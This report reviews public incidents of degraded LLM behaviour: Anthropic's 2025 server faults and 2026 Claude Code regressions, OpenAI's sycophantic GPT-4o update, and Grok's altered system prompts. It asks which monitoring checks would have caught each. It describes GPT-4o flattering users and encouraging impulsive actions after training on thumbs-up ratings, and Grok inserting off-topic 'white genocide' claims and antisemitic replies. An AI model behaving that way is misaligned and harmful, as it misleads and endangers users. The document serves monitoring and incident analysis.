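The first fault sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could read a million tokens at once. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some users got many bad answers while others got none. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

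This kind of fault is hard to see in average scores. Suppose the invented shop had used Sonnet 4, each misrouted reply lost a full point for coherence, and an LLM judge scored 2,000 replies a day. If 0.8% of replies were misrouted, the daily average would fall by 0.008, less than half its standard error. In the hour when 16% were misrouted, the average would fall by 0.16, but the judge would score only about 83 replies. The standard error would then be 0.09, so the fall would not be significant at the 5% level.

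Anthropic was better placed than the shop to find the fault because it could see which server had answered each request. Sixteen of the 2,000 scored replies would have come from the wrong servers, and a one-point gap in average score between those 16 and the rest gives a z-score of about 5. A provider that logs the server with each response can therefore find a fault that its customers can't.

The second fault came from a wrong setting on Anthropic's TPU servers, which use Google's machine-learning chips. Tokens that should almost never appear sometimes got a high probability, so an answer in English could contain a Thai greeting, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. A check that counts letters from each script would catch the greeting only with a strict threshold. Anthropic's example has four Thai letters, which would be 1% of a 400-letter reply, so the shop should flag even one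 letter from an unexpected script.

A format check might also have detected part of the problem. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes Anthropic's notice that users may have seen "malformed responses" and problems with tool calling. Willison found the case notable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded. This makes it easier to understand why Anthropic at first had difficulty interpreting the complaints.

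The third fault was the hardest to find. Before choosing a token, a server selects the most probable candidates. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which token was most probable. Engineers added a workaround.

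On August 26, they deployed what they believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another fault. A fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens could return entirely wrong ones, depending on how many requests the server was processing together and how the model was set up. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could also change the result.

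Such an error can produce a valid object. In the earlier example of constrained decoding, the shop's model had a 71% probability of writing "refund" and a 29% probability of "escalate". If the server drops "refund" from the allowed values, the model can only write "escalate". The response fits the schema and reads well, but a customer who should have had a refund waits for a member of staff.

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, had engineers try changes by hand, and released new versions to a small group of users first. The evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A benchmark that grades only the final answer will miss a wrong token that the model later corrects. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

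Privacy controls slowed the diagnosis because they limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but nobody connected them to that day's server change.

Anthropic took 30 days to deploy a fix for the misrouting, and the rollout to its own services and Google Cloud took until September 16. It disclosed two of the faults on its status page on September 9 (*Model output quality*, 2025) and credited "detailed community reports" with helping to identify them. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process and switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens, which is slightly less efficient. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and to build tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy.

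### Three changes to Claude Code, 2026

Anthropic received similar complaints in early March 2026, but this time the causes were in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products. The API, which other companies' applications use, was unaffected, so probe prompts sent straight to it would not have detected the problems.

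On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. The tests correctly showed the direction of the change, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. Users could change the setting, and Anthropic made it more prominent, but most kept the default. Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7.

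The second change, on March 26, was meant to save money and time when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but it deleted the earlier reasoning again on every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working, but with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

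This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10.

The bug was probably easier to see in the bills than in the text. Claude Code normally caches the start of a conversation to make the next request cheaper. Deleting the reasoning changed the stored text and made the cache useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. A daily chart of cache misses in resumed sessions might have revealed the problem without anyone having to judge the answers.

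The third change was a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions an application gives the model. From April 16, it limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the change internally for several weeks and found no decline. During the investigation, it removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the limit in place, and Anthropic removed the limit on April 20.

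A drop of this size is easy to miss. Suppose the share of 500 programming tasks that a model solves falls from 80% to 77%. A two-proportion test gives a z of 1.2, which is not statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, Anthropic would need about 2,900 tasks for each version, or somewhat fewer if it compared the results task by task. Even a larger set would miss the drop if it left out the kinds of tasks that were affected. Only one of Anthropic's broader evaluations is reported to have shown the actual drop.

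Some users measured the decline themselves. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. The audit found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. An operator can count an agent's steps like this every day, and the count can change even when each final response looks acceptable.

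Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team disputed part of Laurenzo's analysis on Hacker News, saying that a setting introduced in February hides the model's thinking from the screen without reducing it. Anyone who measures reasoning from saved sessions therefore has to check that the logging has not changed.

Estimates of the damage differ widely. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in code quality, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. This does not contradict Anthropic's 3%, which is the effect of one prompt change on one evaluation, not the size of the whole decline.

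Nolan also reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users suspected the company of saving scarce computing power. Anthropic denies that it deliberately makes its models worse, and outsiders have no good way to determine its motive.

Afterwards, Anthropic said more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it edits the system prompt, and to release changes that might reduce intelligence gradually, after a longer trial. It also tested whether its automated code reviewer could have caught the deletion bug. Opus 4.7 found it when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

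### The flattering GPT-4o update, 2025

In the Claude cases, the tests were too weak or checked the wrong things. OpenAI released the update despite a warning from its own testers.

An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. When one user asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the behaviour to too much attention to short-term feedback. It also reports that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

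OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training reward signals. Together, the changes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

Before release, the standard evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve a release tested for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' response.

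The A/B test was not fully independent of the training. OpenAI uses the share of thumbs-up ratings as one measure in these tests, and it had trained the update partly on the same kind of rating. If users reward flattery, a model that learns to flatter will do well in both training and testing. A good score is then weak evidence of the quality it was meant to measure, as it is when the shop keeps retrying until an output passes the validator.

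Reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) found a more specific warning when they interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a chat channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result, but either way, the people who read the answers had noticed a problem that did not appear in the numbers.

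Users complained as soon as the update was out. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt late that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The response was much faster than either of Anthropic's investigations, probably because the fault affected everyone and anyone could recognise it in a screenshot.

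The version that OpenAI restored, which dated from late March, was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept it because it had improved at mathematics, science and programming. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. A shift test that used early April as its reference might have raised an alarm on April 25 and then stopped once OpenAI restored the March version. Detecting the whole change would have required a reference from before the March update.

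The investigation also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases extend beyond the few days of the April update, and they don't establish that flattery caused the crises. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet look for signs of self-harm or distress.

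OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat problems with a model's personality or reliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned a trial phase for users who volunteer to give feedback.

### Grok's system prompt, 2025

The bad outputs from Grok, xAI's chatbot, were easier to recognise. Grok replies publicly to posts on the social network X, so anyone can read its mistakes. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which X users got a version of Grok with a modified system prompt.

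The first incident was in February, when Grok briefly blocked results that said Elon Musk, xAI's founder, and Donald Trump spread misinformation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). An xAI cofounder blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval. Output checks rarely catch this kind of omission, because it produces no offensive text and an answer that leaves out certain sources can be polite and coherent.

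In the second incident, on May 14, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In one example from the technology news site VentureBeat, the question was about why business software is hard to replace. The replies were coherent in themselves and sometimes cited statistics, so a judge given only the reply might have passed them. Comparing each reply with the question would probably have flagged many of them.

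According to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, users noticed the problem with Grok, which lasted several hours. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change and bypassed its review process. The company began publishing Grok's prompts, promised stricter controls on edits, and announced a round-the-clock team to handle bad answers "not caught by automated systems".

The most explicit outputs came less than two months later. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes unprompted. A software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had added old instructions to Grok's prompt. xAI found the responsible lines by experimenting with the prompt. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it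 to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it tended to continue any hate speech already in a thread.

The update was live for 16 hours. xAI says it observed the bad responses on the morning of July 8, so at least three hours passed before the shutdown at about 3 p.m. A toxicity classifier would probably have flagged many of the replies during the night. xAI did not say in its statement whether it was running one, so the cause could have been a missing check, an alarm nobody acted on, or a classifier that failed on text it should have caught.

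xAI deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the system and published the new prompt. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* points out that the new version still encourages politically incorrect claims if there is good evidence for them. The same article criticises xAI for revealing little about how it trains the model.

Checking the prompt might have caught all three incidents without reading any output. Before sending a prompt, an application can compute a short code from it, called a hash, and compare it with the hash of the approved version. Any edit to the prompt changes the hash. The application has to check the final text that reaches the model. In July, other software added the instructions, so a check on the stored prompt file might have found nothing wrong.

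### Which checks would probably have fired

The entries in this table are inferences from the published accounts, not results the companies reported. They assume that checks like those in the earlier sections were running on live traffic. Coherence checks include counting scripts and comparing the reply with the question.

| Case | Format | Toxicity | Coherence | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2025: wrong servers | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely at 0.8%, possibly at 16% |
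| Claude 2025: stray characters | Possibly | Unlikely | Probably | Probably, in the count of stray letters |
| Claude 2025: dropped token | Possibly | Unlikely | Possibly | Possibly |
| Claude Code 2026: lower effort | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Probably, in tokens per response |
| Claude Code 2026: lost reasoning | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly, if a judge reads whole sessions | Probably, in cache misses |
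| Claude Code 2026: length limit | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Probably, in reply length |
| GPT-4o 2025: flattery | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly, if someone counts praise |
| Grok, February 2025 | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Grok, May 2025 | Unlikely | Possibly | Probably | Probably, in topics |
| Grok, July 2025 | Unlikely | Probably | Possibly | Probably, in toxicity scores |

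The shift column makes shift detection look more useful than it would have been in practice. Anthropic lowered the effort and limited the length on purpose, so its staff would have taken an alarm about fewer tokens or shorter replies as a sign that the change was working. To find the harm, they also had to measure answer quality.

The cases are a selected sample, so the table cannot show what share of failures automated checks catch. A company that stops a faulty update before release has little reason to write about it. The table also omits faults that nobody noticed and many that affected too few people to cause a public outcry. Programmers who pay for Claude Code complain in detail and in public, whereas the shop's customers would probably buy elsewhere without complaining.

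Providers also leave many changes unexplained. Nebius AI was one of the providers that gave Chauvin and colleagues no details of suspected changes, though it told them that it makes changes regularly.
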